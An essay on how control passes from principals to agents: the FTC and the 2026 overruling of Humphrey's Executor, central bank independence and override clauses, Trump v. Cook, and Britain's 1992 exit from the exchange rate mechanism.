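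In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and it wrote broadly about his power over the executive branch. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it distinguished a postmaster from a commissioner of the FTC, which it said exercised "no part of the executive power". It called the agency's work "quasi-legislative" when the agency filled in the details of a law or reported to Congress, and "quasi-judicial" when it ruled on cases or advised a court. The Court therefore concluded that Congress could restrict the President's power to dismiss commissioners.

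Justices later questioned the category. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that "quasi" was "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". In 1988 the Court admitted in a footnote that the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". The Court still left the 1935 ruling in place, but in 2010 and 2020 it declined to extend that ruling to new kinds of agency.

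In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the FTC had accumulated powers under some 80 statutes. It writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, sometimes for billions of dollars. He reasoned that all of this is executive power, so the President must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

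Neither side of the Court identified a step in the FTC's 90 years of growth that had changed the agency's character. Roberts thought the FTC had already been executive in 1935 and that the earlier Court had described it wrongly. Sotomayor argued that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and enforce them, and that the powers it had gained since were changes at the margins. If some of those powers did go too far, she argued, the Court could have removed them and left the commissioners their protection.

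Roberts also declined to say where executive power ends, because the FTC's activities fell "well within the heartland" of it. This is reasonable under a vague standard, since a judge with a clear case need not settle the borderline ones, but it gives other agencies little guidance. The Court left open the position of bodies such as the Tax Court, and on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. Sotomayor predicted chaos, and asked how closely an agency must resemble the early national banks to qualify for similar treatment, and what happens if Congress adds new functions to one that does. Roberts thought the old rule was no clearer, and listed several incompatible readings of it from recent litigation, including one that covered agencies with some executive power "but not a lot".

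Whether the ruling restored control or removed it depends on whose control is meant. Roberts held that voters can hold the President responsible for what agencies do only if he can dismiss the people who run them. Sotomayor saw the ruling as a "bait and switch" on Congress, which had given agencies power on the understanding that the President would not fully control it. Her evidence is strong in some cases. For example, within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill for the National Labor Relations Board expressly to take advantage of it. Gorsuch voted with Roberts but shared Sotomayor's concern, and warned that the powers of the "fourth branch" had simply passed to the President.

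Gorsuch acknowledged a limit to the argument from reliance. Congress also gave broad powers to agencies whose heads the President could always dismiss, so it would probably have delegated a good deal even without *Humphrey's Executor*. But Sotomayor is right that the Court did not return the independent commissions' powers to Congress. Congress had given them to commissioners with some independence from the White House, and the President now has them.

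### Whether Congress ever lost control

Roberts argued that Congress had been more than a bystander. Commissions independent of the President were still subject to politics, he said, and often became more obedient to Congress. Political scientists have debated such claims since the early 1980s, with the FTC as their main example.

During the 1970s the FTC became unusually active, and in 1978 it proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Congress reacted angrily. In 1980 it briefly let the agency's funding lapse and passed a law that curbed its powers. The usual interpretation is that the FTC had been acting outside Congress's control until Congress intervened.

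Barry Weingast and Mark Moran rejected this reading in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). They argued that the FTC had been active because the senators on its oversight subcommittee wanted it to be. By the end of the decade many of those senators had left, and their successors preferred a quieter agency. Weingast and Moran also found that the kinds of cases the FTC took up varied with how liberal its overseers' voting records were. If they were right, Congress had been in control even in the years when it hardly seemed to intervene.

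Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz suggested how that could work in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They compared two ways of supervising an agency. Congress can send out "police patrols", examining a sample of an agency's decisions for problems. Or it can install "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain to Congress and go to court. Politicians have good reason to prefer alarms, because others do most of the watching and the voters who complain are grateful for help. The comment and review procedures of 1946 work partly in this way. In the worked example, alarms let a legislature with time for 500 reviews use them on decisions that somebody has complained about. But people without money or organisation may be unable to raise an alarm.

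In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), Terry Moe criticized the whole approach for explaining too little about how Congress would make an agency obey, and for neglecting the President, the courts and the agency's own aims. He also reexamined the FTC's history and disputed Weingast and Moran's account of it. Presidents chose the commission's chairmen, for example, and an agency may move in the same direction as a subcommittee because both are responding to something else. Moe was right that influence falls well short of control, but his critique doesn't show that Congress was powerless, and the events of 1980 suggest it wasn't.

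The dispute is hard to settle because Congress would rarely intervene whether it had perfect control over an agency or none. An agency that is sure Congress would reverse an unwelcome decision won't make one, so Congress has nothing to reverse. Congress would also reverse nothing if it had no power over the agency, even if the agency made decisions Congress disliked.

A small calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose an agency would like to make 400 decisions that Congress opposes, and Congress catches and reverses a fraction *p* of those it does make. Suppose also that the agency grows more cautious as *p* rises, and attempts only a fraction 1 − *p* of the 400. The number of reversals is then

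400 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0 or 1, there are no reversals. With *p* at 0.1, the agency attempts 360 unwelcome decisions and Congress reverses 36. With *p* at 0.9, it attempts only 40 and Congress still reverses 36. Counting reversals therefore can't show whether 324 unwelcome decisions stand or only 4. Aghion and Tirole mention the same difficulty in measuring real authority, because a count of overrulings has to allow for proposals that a subordinate never makes because he expects to lose.

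Better evidence would come from a change in what Congress wants, which is roughly what Weingast and Moran looked for, or in its power to intervene. That power changed in 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. These vetoes let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law, often by the vote of one chamber. Congress had written them into nearly 300 statutory provisions over about 50 years, and in 1982 it used one to stop an FTC rule on the sale of used cars. If the vetoes had been keeping agencies in line, agencies should have strayed further from Congress's wishes after 1983. But Congress had other tools, including budgets and hearings, so this comparison would not isolate the vetoes' effect cleanly.

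On the four tests, Congress does best on the right to overrule. It may still amend or repeal any delegation, although after *Chadha* it needs a new law to do so. It can also see a good deal of what agencies do, since they publish their proposed rules and affected companies complain quickly. It usually has time to act before a major rule takes effect, because making one often takes years. But it lacks the attention to examine more than a small share of the agencies' work.

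The most serious problem is that delegated power is hard to take back. Gorsuch describes a "ratchet effect", which arises because a President who benefits from a delegation will probably veto its repeal. If everyone votes, Congress can delegate power with 218 representatives and 51 senators, but it needs 290 and 67 to override a veto. The effect is weaker when the President also wants to cut the agency back. Congress also has easier ways to interfere. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, which would let the Senate stall it by refusing to confirm new ones. But the President could veto that rule too, and stalling an agency would not let Congress direct it.

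From 1935 until 2026, the President could not lawfully dismiss an FTC commissioner at will, and people knew this at the time. He still kept much of his influence because he appointed commissioners and, in later decades, chose the chair, and the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. He also had some formal authority that he rarely used. No statute expressly protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, as Gorsuch points out, but for decades Presidents and courts generally behaved as if one did. Nobody has found a year after which Congress clearly could not have controlled the FTC. It was still able to cut off the commission's funding in 1980, although critics could have dated Congress's loss of control to the late 1970s.

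## Delegation that can be taken back: central bank independence

On 6 May 1997, five days after the Labour Party won a general election, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates from then on, instead of ministers. This transfer of control has a clear date, unlike Congress's loss of control over the FTC, if that ever happened. Parliament then passed a law that set the Bank's goals and gave ministers a way to take back the power to set rates.

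A central bank issues a country's money and sets the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow overnight. A higher rate makes loans more expensive, which slows spending and eventually the rise in prices. A government that controls the rate can make voters feel richer before an election, so it is not obvious why any government would give up that control.

### Why governments give up the interest rate

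The usual explanation is that a government can sometimes get more of what it wants by giving up the ability to choose. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan made in advance may no longer be the best choice when it is time to carry it out. People who foresee this will not believe that the government will follow the plan. The argument has four steps when applied to inflation.

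1. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year, based on the inflation they expect.
2. If inflation then turns out higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises above its normal level.
3. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then create more.
4. Workers and firms know this, so they expect high inflation from the start. The government ends up with the inflation but not the extra output.

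Suppose inflation is *π* percent, people expected *x* percent, and output exceeds its normal level by *π* − *x* percent. The government would like no inflation and output 4% above normal, and cares equally about both. It wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

*π*² + (*π* − *x* − 4)².

If people expect no inflation, the government's loss is 16 if it keeps its promise and only 8 if it creates 2% inflation, so it breaks the promise. If people expect 2%, its best choice is 3%. Expectations settle only at 4%, where the government gains nothing from a further surprise. Output is then at its normal level and the loss is 32, twice what it would be if the government could not break its promise.

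In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed as a remedy that the government appoint a central banker who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than the government does. The banker should still care somewhat about output, because one who cared only about inflation would do nothing to soften a recession. The table adds unpredictable shocks that hit after people have formed their expectations and typically move output by 4% (their standard deviation). It measures every loss by the government's own preferences.

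| Weight the decision-maker puts on output, relative to inflation | Average inflation | Average loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the government itself) | 4% | 32 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 17 | 27.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 16 | 32 |

When there are shocks, the government does best with the banker in the middle row, even though she will often refuse its requests. Giving up control of the interest rate helps the government reach its own goal, much as the shepherd gains from not directing each sheep.

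American politicians faced the problem long before economists described it. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts recounts that the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress then realised that it had to restrain itself, and in 1781 it turned to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

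One weakness of the argument is that the problem arises in the model only if policymakers want to push output above normal. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that his colleagues there had never tried to do this. His observation is better evidence about central bankers than about politicians facing an election, though.

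Bennett McCallum raised a harder objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that would break a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the central bank alone. If ministers could easily take back control of interest rates overnight, people should still expect 4% inflation. So delegation works only if reversing it is difficult, but if it is too difficult, the government has no practical way to take back control.

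One way to ease this tension is to delegate less. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished independence over goals from independence over instruments. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. It chooses the interest rate, but the Chancellor sets the inflation target, which has been 2% since 2003. The Fed has some of both. Congress requires it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but Fed officials decided for themselves in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. The Chancellor can change the Bank's target by letter, whereas Congress would need to pass a law to change the Fed's.

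### Three handovers with dates

In the United States, control over interest rates passed to the Federal Reserve in 1951 through an agreement with the Treasury rather than a statute. During the Second World War the Fed had agreed to hold down interest rates so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply, and it kept a ceiling on long-term rates afterwards. By early 1951 the Korean War was pushing up prices, and the Fed wanted to stop holding rates down. President Harry Truman called the Fed's policy committee to the White House on 31 January, and his staff then announced that the committee had promised to support him. Marriner Eccles, a member of the Fed's board, gave the press the Fed's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced that they had reached "full accord", and the Fed began to withdraw its support for the price of government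 bonds.

Congress had passed no law, so the Fed's formal authority was the same after the Accord as before it. The Accord changed who made the decisions in practice, and that change could be reversed. White House tapes recorded President Richard Nixon pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for low interest rates before the 1972 election. The Accord is a good date for the start of the Fed's independence, which was still incomplete under Nixon.

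New Zealand passed a law in 1989 that made stable prices the central bank's main task. The finance minister and the governor had to sign a public agreement on an inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, and a governor who missed it could lose the job. Parliament has since changed the bank's goal more easily than most of those who handed over control in this history could change their instructions. It added employment in 2018 and removed it in 2023, after a change of government.

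Britain's date is the clearest, but even there the change was gradual. The Bank's new committee first set rates in June 1997, and the Bank of England Act came into force only in June 1998. In the year between, the Bank had real authority because the Chancellor let it, while he kept formal authority. The process had begun in 1994, when the Treasury started publishing the minutes of the monthly meetings between the Chancellor and the Governor, so a Chancellor who rejected the Governor's advice had to do so in public. Kenneth Clarke rejected it in 1995, which shows that ministers still decided. The borderline zone for the interest rate therefore lies between 1995 and June 1997, and anyone who followed the news could have recognised it.

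### Overrides that nobody has used

All three of the following countries wrote a way back into law.

| Country | What ministers may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (section 12 of the 1989 Act) | Order the bank to pursue a different economic objective | An order lasts at most 12 months and is public |
| Canada (section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, as amended in 1967) | Give the governor a written directive on monetary policy | It must be specific, cover a stated period and be public |
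| Britain (section 19 of the 1998 Act) | Give the Bank directions on monetary policy | An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case |

Section 19 also requires the Treasury to be satisfied that its directions are "required in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". Canada's clause followed a bitter quarrel between the government and the governor, James Coyne, whose policies it disliked. In 1961 the government tried to remove him by having Parliament declare his post vacant. The Senate refused, and Coyne resigned. The clause makes clear that the government has final authority, but it has to exercise that authority in public, and a governor who received a directive would probably resign.

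By the mid-2020s no government had used any of these clauses. They may still influence policy, unlike the British monarch's veto, which was last used in 1708 and is probably dead. A central bank that expects ministers to overrule it may give way first, as an agency may with Congress. In Susanne Lohmann's model, from *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government can overrule the central banker at a fixed cost. The banker does as she likes in normal times, but in a severe crisis she gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

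In the earlier example, suppose people expect no inflation, the banker cares only about inflation, and overruling her would cause the government 40 units of loss through market turmoil and embarrassment. In a normal year the government would gain only 8 units by overruling her, so it leaves her alone. In a recession that cuts output by 4%, it would gain 32, which is still not enough. If output falls by 6%, it would gain 50 and would overrule her. But if she allows inflation of about 0.5%, the gain falls to 40 and the government has no reason to act. The possibility of being overruled has therefore changed her policy slightly.

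If the penalty for overriding the banker were 1,000 instead, the government would never do it in any plausible recession, and the banker could ignore the clause even though the wording of the law would be identical. So an unused override is evidence of control only to the extent that the government could bear the penalty for using it, and nobody knows how large that penalty is until a government uses the override.

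Turkey gives some idea of how much damage taking back control can do. In 2018 its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, gained the power to dismiss the central bank's governor by decree, and he dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last of them, Naci Ağbal, had raised the interest rate to 19% two days earlier. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere at the time, so the dismissals can't account for all of that inflation. A British Chancellor who used section 19 in a real emergency, with Parliament's consent, might also do much less damage than a president who dismisses a governor for raising rates.

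### Independence in law and in practice

The most widely used measure of central bank independence comes from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti's *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1 on each of sixteen points, then combined the scores using fixed weights. Limits on lending to the government count for 50% of the total, the governor's appointment, term and dismissal for 20%, the bank's authority over policy for 15%, and its objectives for 15%.

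These weights are a judgement, and they can give odd results. A bank could score 0.50 even if it took orders on interest rates from a minister who could dismiss its governor at will, provided that the law strictly forbade it to lend to the government. Davide Romelli built a broader index in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (2022), which covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and adds criteria such as the bank's finances and its duty to report. He scored the laws year by year, so his data show the year in which a law changed, but not whether anyone obeyed it.

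Because a central bank may be less independent in practice than in law, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often governors left office. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year on average between 1950 and 1989, whatever the law provided. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where rapid turnover of governors went with higher inflation. Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a long-serving governor may be one who obeys the government.

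The best-known evidence for the benefits of central bank independence is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers' *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, but 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the least independent. The paper found no connection between independence and growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get low inflation without sacrificing growth or jobs. But 16 countries is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued at the time that where banks and investors strongly oppose inflation, they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. If he was right, copying Germany's central bank law would not be enough to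 bring another country's inflation down to Germany's level.

For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton only six. A conversation is not necessarily pressure, so Drechsel used the well-documented case of Nixon and Burns to separate pressure from ordinary contact in a statistical model of the economy. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises American prices by roughly 8% in the long run without any lasting gain in output. The size of the estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, but its direction is consistent with Kydland and Prescott's argument. The law on the Fed's independence barely changed while the pressure rose and fell.

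Politicians in other countries also apply such pressure. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder looked for it in country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. Politicians nearly always wanted looser policy, and legal independence gave little protection, even to banks that scored high on it.

### Powers that grew without a new handover

Central banks did not become as powerful as they are now on any of the famous dates. The Fed's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in mid-2008 to about $4.5 trillion by the end of 2014. In 2022 it owned almost $9 trillion, mostly government bonds and mortgage securities that it had bought to hold down long-term interest rates. In September 2008 it also agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company, under a 1932 provision for "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress had granted these powers decades earlier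 without foreseeing that the Fed would use them this way.

Elected politicians did oversee these interventions, though sometimes only afterwards. In 2010, about two years after the AIG loan, Congress barred the Fed from designing emergency loans for a single company and required the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending programmes. In 2020 Congress set aside $454 billion to back such programmes during the pandemic. That November the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend several of them, and they closed at the end of the year. In Britain, the Treasury agreed to cover any losses on the Bank of England's bond purchases, and successive Chancellors approved the maximum size of the purchases in public letters.

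In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks what a democracy may properly hand to people it can't vote out. He argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from politics only if it can state the goal clearly, society's preferences about that goal are fairly stable, and politicians have trouble committing to the goal themselves, as they do with low inflation. The agency's tools must be likely to work, it must not make big choices about who gains and who loses, and the legislature must be able to supervise it. Tucker also wants lawmakers to settle in advance what happens when an emergency takes an agency to the edge of its powers.

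Setting interest rates meets these conditions fairly well. Buying mortgage securities is more doubtful, because it favours people who borrow to buy homes over other borrowers. But raising interest rates also hurts borrowers and helps savers, so Tucker's condition can rule out only deliberate choices between groups, and it is often unclear which choices are deliberate. The conditions are most useful when legislators apply them routinely. If legislators asked whether they would have delegated each new power on its own, they would be less likely to miss a long series of small extensions.

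### An exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. No president had attempted this in the Fed's 111 years. The head of a federal housing agency had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss FTC commissioners at will, but ruled the same day, by five votes to four, that Cook could stay while the courts considered her case.

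Governors serve for 14 years unless the President removes them "for cause". The government argued that courts could not review what he counted as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough anyway. Roberts, writing for the majority, thought either reading would let the President dismiss governors more or less at will. He held that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The President must also tell a governor the charges and let her answer them, a requirement that Trump's post "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet.

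Roberts relied on history to explain why the Constitution allows this protection for the Fed but not for the FTC. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and kept both largely free of presidential control. He concluded that the founders did not want politicians to interfere with monetary policy, and that the Fed continues their tradition.

In the same history, politicians did take this delegation back. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811 and regretted it within five years. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. The country then had no central bank until 1913, and Roberts gives Jackson much of the blame for the financial panics of those years. That may overstate the harm Jackson's decision did, since the worst wave of American bank failures came in the early 1930s, when the Fed already existed.

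Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the early banks were poor precedents, because they held no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy. He pointed out that Paul Warburg, the architect of the Fed, had taken the German central bank as his model and called the 1913 Act "a most radical change". Thomas thought it plainly contradictory to hold that all executive power belongs to the President and that the Fed's board may exercise some of it independently of him. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout", and whether all the Fed's powers over banks are close enough to monetary policy to qualify.

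The Fed's position is stronger than the vote makes it look, because only Thomas thought the protection unconstitutional. Barrett, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch mainly objected that the Court had decided too much too early. The government had not challenged the protection. For now, the Fed is the only exception to the rule that the President may dismiss senior executive officials at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

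Barrett's questions are hard to answer using the Court's reasoning. The case for keeping politicians away from interest rates is strong, but it doesn't obviously extend to debit card fees, which the Fed also regulates. Roberts conceded in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". In effect, the powers the Fed already had in June 2026 are safe, but any it gains later may not be. This cutoff has little to do with principle, but it at least stops Congress from expanding the exception one statute at a time.

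The Court left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure, and he did. The White House told Cook that he was considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*). In October he set up a committee to question her (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). It shares the name "committee of inquiry" with a Taft-era panel that Roberts had mentioned in his opinion. Trump chose its three members from his own administration, including his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. In November Cook refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision that Trump had already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration has set the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair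 Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

### How much control the principals kept

Parliament and Congress do well on most of the four tests. Both may overrule their central bank by passing a law, and Parliament may also do so by approving an order under section 19. Both can see what their central bank is doing, because it publishes its decisions, minutes and forecasts, and its head answers legislators' questions in public. They usually have time to act, because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices. Emergency lending is the exception. The Fed arranged the AIG loan within days and had committed the money before Congress could respond.

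The weak point is the difficulty of taking control back, though some of that difficulty is deliberate, for the reason McCallum gave. Other obstacles are less deliberate, since investors may punish a government that interferes, and capital flows limit what any national authority can do with interest rates anyway. The government still chooses the target, so it would be odd to say that Parliament lost control of monetary policy in 1997, even though it stopped choosing the interest rate.

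Unlike Congress, the President has no right to overrule the Fed, and he influences it mainly by choosing governors and the chairman. If he dismisses Cook, the dismissal will have an exact date, but his influence could also grow without such an event. Roberts warned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, governors would keep that in mind when voting. The law would stay the same, and an observer who saw the Fed cut interest rates could not tell whether the governors had reassessed the economy or were afraid of losing their jobs.

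## Control that passes to no one: exchange rates and capital markets

Members of Congress can summon the chair of the Federal Reserve to explain an interest rate they dislike, but they have nobody to summon about the dollar's exchange rate. Importers, pension funds, tourists and speculators together produce that rate by buying and selling dollars, and none of them decides what it will be.

A government can lose control of an outcome such as its exchange rate without anyone else gaining it. Suppose a central bank has promised to buy its own currency at a fixed price and holds $20 billion in foreign money to do so. A thousand investors each own $40 million worth of the currency. If 400 of them sell, the bank pays out $16 billion and the price holds, but if 600 want to sell, the bank runs out of foreign money and the price falls. The government no longer controls the price, but no investor does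 either, since each chose only whether to sell.

Passing control to a market differs from delegating it to an agency, which a legislature can question, instruct or reorganise. A central banker may also give way to avoid being overruled, but a market has no one in charge who could do so. A government can only change the conditions under which people trade, for example by raising interest rates or restricting who may send money abroad.

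### What a government has to give up

Economists call the main constraint on these choices the trilemma. A country can have only two of these three things at once: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders, and an interest rate chosen to suit its own economy.

1. Country A fixes the value of its currency in terms of country B's. If investors trust the promise, they treat the two currencies as equally good.
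2. Money can move freely, so investors put it wherever it earns more interest.
3. Country B's interest rate is 8%. Country A is in a recession and cuts its own rate to 5%, so investors sell A's currency to earn the extra 3%.
4. To keep the price from falling, A's central bank has to buy what they sell, using its reserves of foreign money.
5. Before the reserves run out, A must raise its rate back to about 8%, stop people from moving their money, or let its currency fall.

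A's interest rate has to equal B's rate plus the yearly fall that investors expect in A's currency. If investors trust a fixed exchange rate, they expect no fall, so A has to match B's rate. If B's rate is 8% and investors expect A's currency to fall by 10% over the year, A has to offer 18%.

*International Monetary Relations* (Obstfeld and Taylor, 2017) recounts how countries have given up different things at different times. Under the gold standard before 1914, they gave up control of their interest rates. The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 fixed exchange rates to the dollar but let governments restrict capital flows, which left them some control over interest rates. Since 1973, most rich countries have let their currencies float. *The Trilemma in History* (Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor, 2004) studied more than 130 years of interest rates and found that the trilemma largely held.

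The economist Hélène Rey objects that floating a currency no longer protects a country much, because global banks spread American financial conditions around the world. She thinks a country must choose between open capital markets and an independent monetary policy. Obstfeld and Taylor accept that the protection is incomplete, but point to evidence that countries with floating currencies still suffer less from foreign shocks. Even if they are right, a government that floats its currency gets less control over its economy than the simple version of the trilemma implies.

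The trilemma shows what a country gives up, but not when, because capital markets open by degrees. Even under Bretton Woods, companies could move money abroad by paying foreign bills early or late. Klein and Shambaugh found that broad, long-standing controls free a country with a fixed exchange rate from having to follow foreign interest rates, but narrow, temporary ones don't. A country that removes its controls one at a time may therefore lose its monetary independence well before it removes the last one.

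### Six candidate dates

| Date | What changed | What governments could still do |
|---|---|---|
| August 1971 | President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold | Agree on new fixed rates, as they did that December |
| March 1973 | The main industrial countries let their currencies float | Go back to fixed rates |
| 1974 | The United States ended its capital controls | Keep their own controls, as most did |
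| October 1979 | Britain suspended its exchange controls | Restore them under a 1947 act that Parliament repealed only in 1987 |
| March 1983 | France's Socialist government chose austerity over leaving the European system of fixed rates | Leave, or tighten controls, as France did that month for its own tourists |
| June 1988 | A European directive required member states to free capital movements, most of them by mid-1990 | Use a safeguard clause for up to six months |

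In 1971 and 1973 governments lost control of exchange rates but gained freedom to set interest rates, so it is odd to count those years simply as a loss. Nobody at the time could have known that the change would last. Obstfeld and Taylor say governments intended the 1973 float as a stopgap. From 1974 onwards, governments also gave up the means of fixing their currencies again without losing control of interest rates.

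### Black Wednesday

Britain fixed its currency again in October 1990, when it joined the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM). The pound could fall no lower than 2.778 German marks. According to *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef, 2022), the government joined mainly to bring down inflation, much as other governments have delegated interest rates to a central bank. But British rates now depended on those of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which had no duty to consider Britain. In 1992 the Bundesbank kept its rates high while Britain was in recession.

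Naef used the Bank of England's archives to reconstruct the crisis. On 8 September the Bank's currency dealers found the pound "uncomfortable but not under great pressure". On the evening of the 15th, news agencies reported remarks by the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, suggesting that other currencies might need to be devalued, as the Italian lira had just been. The pound fell below its floor overnight.

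By 9 am on 16 September, the Bank had spent over £1 billion buying pounds. At 11 am it raised its interest rate from 10% to 12%. Huhne, Macintyre and Eisenhammer recount in *The breaking of the pound* that the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, watched a Reuters screen for the pound to rise, but it didn't. At 2.15 pm the Bank announced a rise to 15% from the next day, which it later cancelled. At 4 pm it told other central banks that Britain was leaving the ERM, and at 7.30 pm Lamont told the public. By then the Bank had spent $22 billion.

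The higher rates had so little effect because a week's interest was small compared with what a trader could gain if the pound fell. Borrowing pounds for a week costs about 0.19% at a yearly rate of 10%, and about 0.29% at 15%. A trader who sells the borrowed pounds gains about 10% if the pound falls by 10% that week. The bet is therefore profitable on average if the chance of such a fall is above roughly 2% at the lower rate, or roughly 3% at the higher rate. To offset a 50% chance of a 10% fall within the week, the Bank would have needed a rate of about 260% a year. Sweden raised its overnight rate to 500% that day, and still had to let its currency float in November.

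The Bank received pounds in exchange for the $22 billion, so it lost only the amount by which those pounds fell in value. The UK Treasury put the loss at £3.3 billion as of February 1994 in an official minute, *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005). Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that the Treasury compared the actual reserves with what they would have been worth without intervention.

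Neither the fund manager George Soros nor Schlesinger controlled the selling that day, though one could argue that either did. Soros became famous as the man who broke the Bank of England, and his fund reportedly bet about $10 billion against the pound. But people traded some $880 billion worth of currencies a day worldwide, and Soros could profit only if many others sold too. The case for Schlesinger is stronger, since Naef estimates that pressure on the pound would have been far lower without his remarks. Still, he could set off the selling without being able to direct it. Naef's estimate comes from a statistical model of a few ordinary months, so it is little help in judging how a panic might have started some other way.

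Naef also thinks that currency markets had become too big for the Bank of England, which could still overpower them in 1952. But by his own figures, the French central bank spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, more than Britain had, and bought all of it back within five weeks at a small profit. France had more German support and a government more determined to stay in the ERM. Even so, the ERM's members had to widen most of its limits to 15% in August 1993, after another wave of selling.

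The crisis has an exact date, 16 September 1992, but that is when the government discovered that it couldn't hold the pound by any means it was willing to use. Some officials had suspected as much for years. In November 1985, when Britain was considering joining the Exchange Rate Mechanism, they warned that intervention "would be of very limited use" against outflows that could be "potentially vast". Foreigners' holdings of pounds in London had grown from 3.6% of national output in 1973 to 10.7%. Peter Sedgwick, one of the officials involved, describes the episode in OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023). Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, called the officials' analysis flawed. He was wrong about the danger, but France's experience suggests that the outcome wasn't certain in 1985. The borderline zone probably runs from the end of exchange controls in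 1979 to the morning of the crisis.

Britain also regained the power to set interest rates for its own economy that evening, and had cut them to 6% by January 1993. An internal Treasury study reported by The Independent concluded that the economic recovery would probably not have survived without this change.

### Whether states lost control or gave it away

The political economist Susan Strange thought states had lost authority they were unlikely to recover. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), she argued that much of it had gone to large companies and some of it to nobody. In her view, governments' growing interference in citizens' daily lives disguises the loss. She added in *The Declining Authority of States* that heads of government may be the last to notice it.

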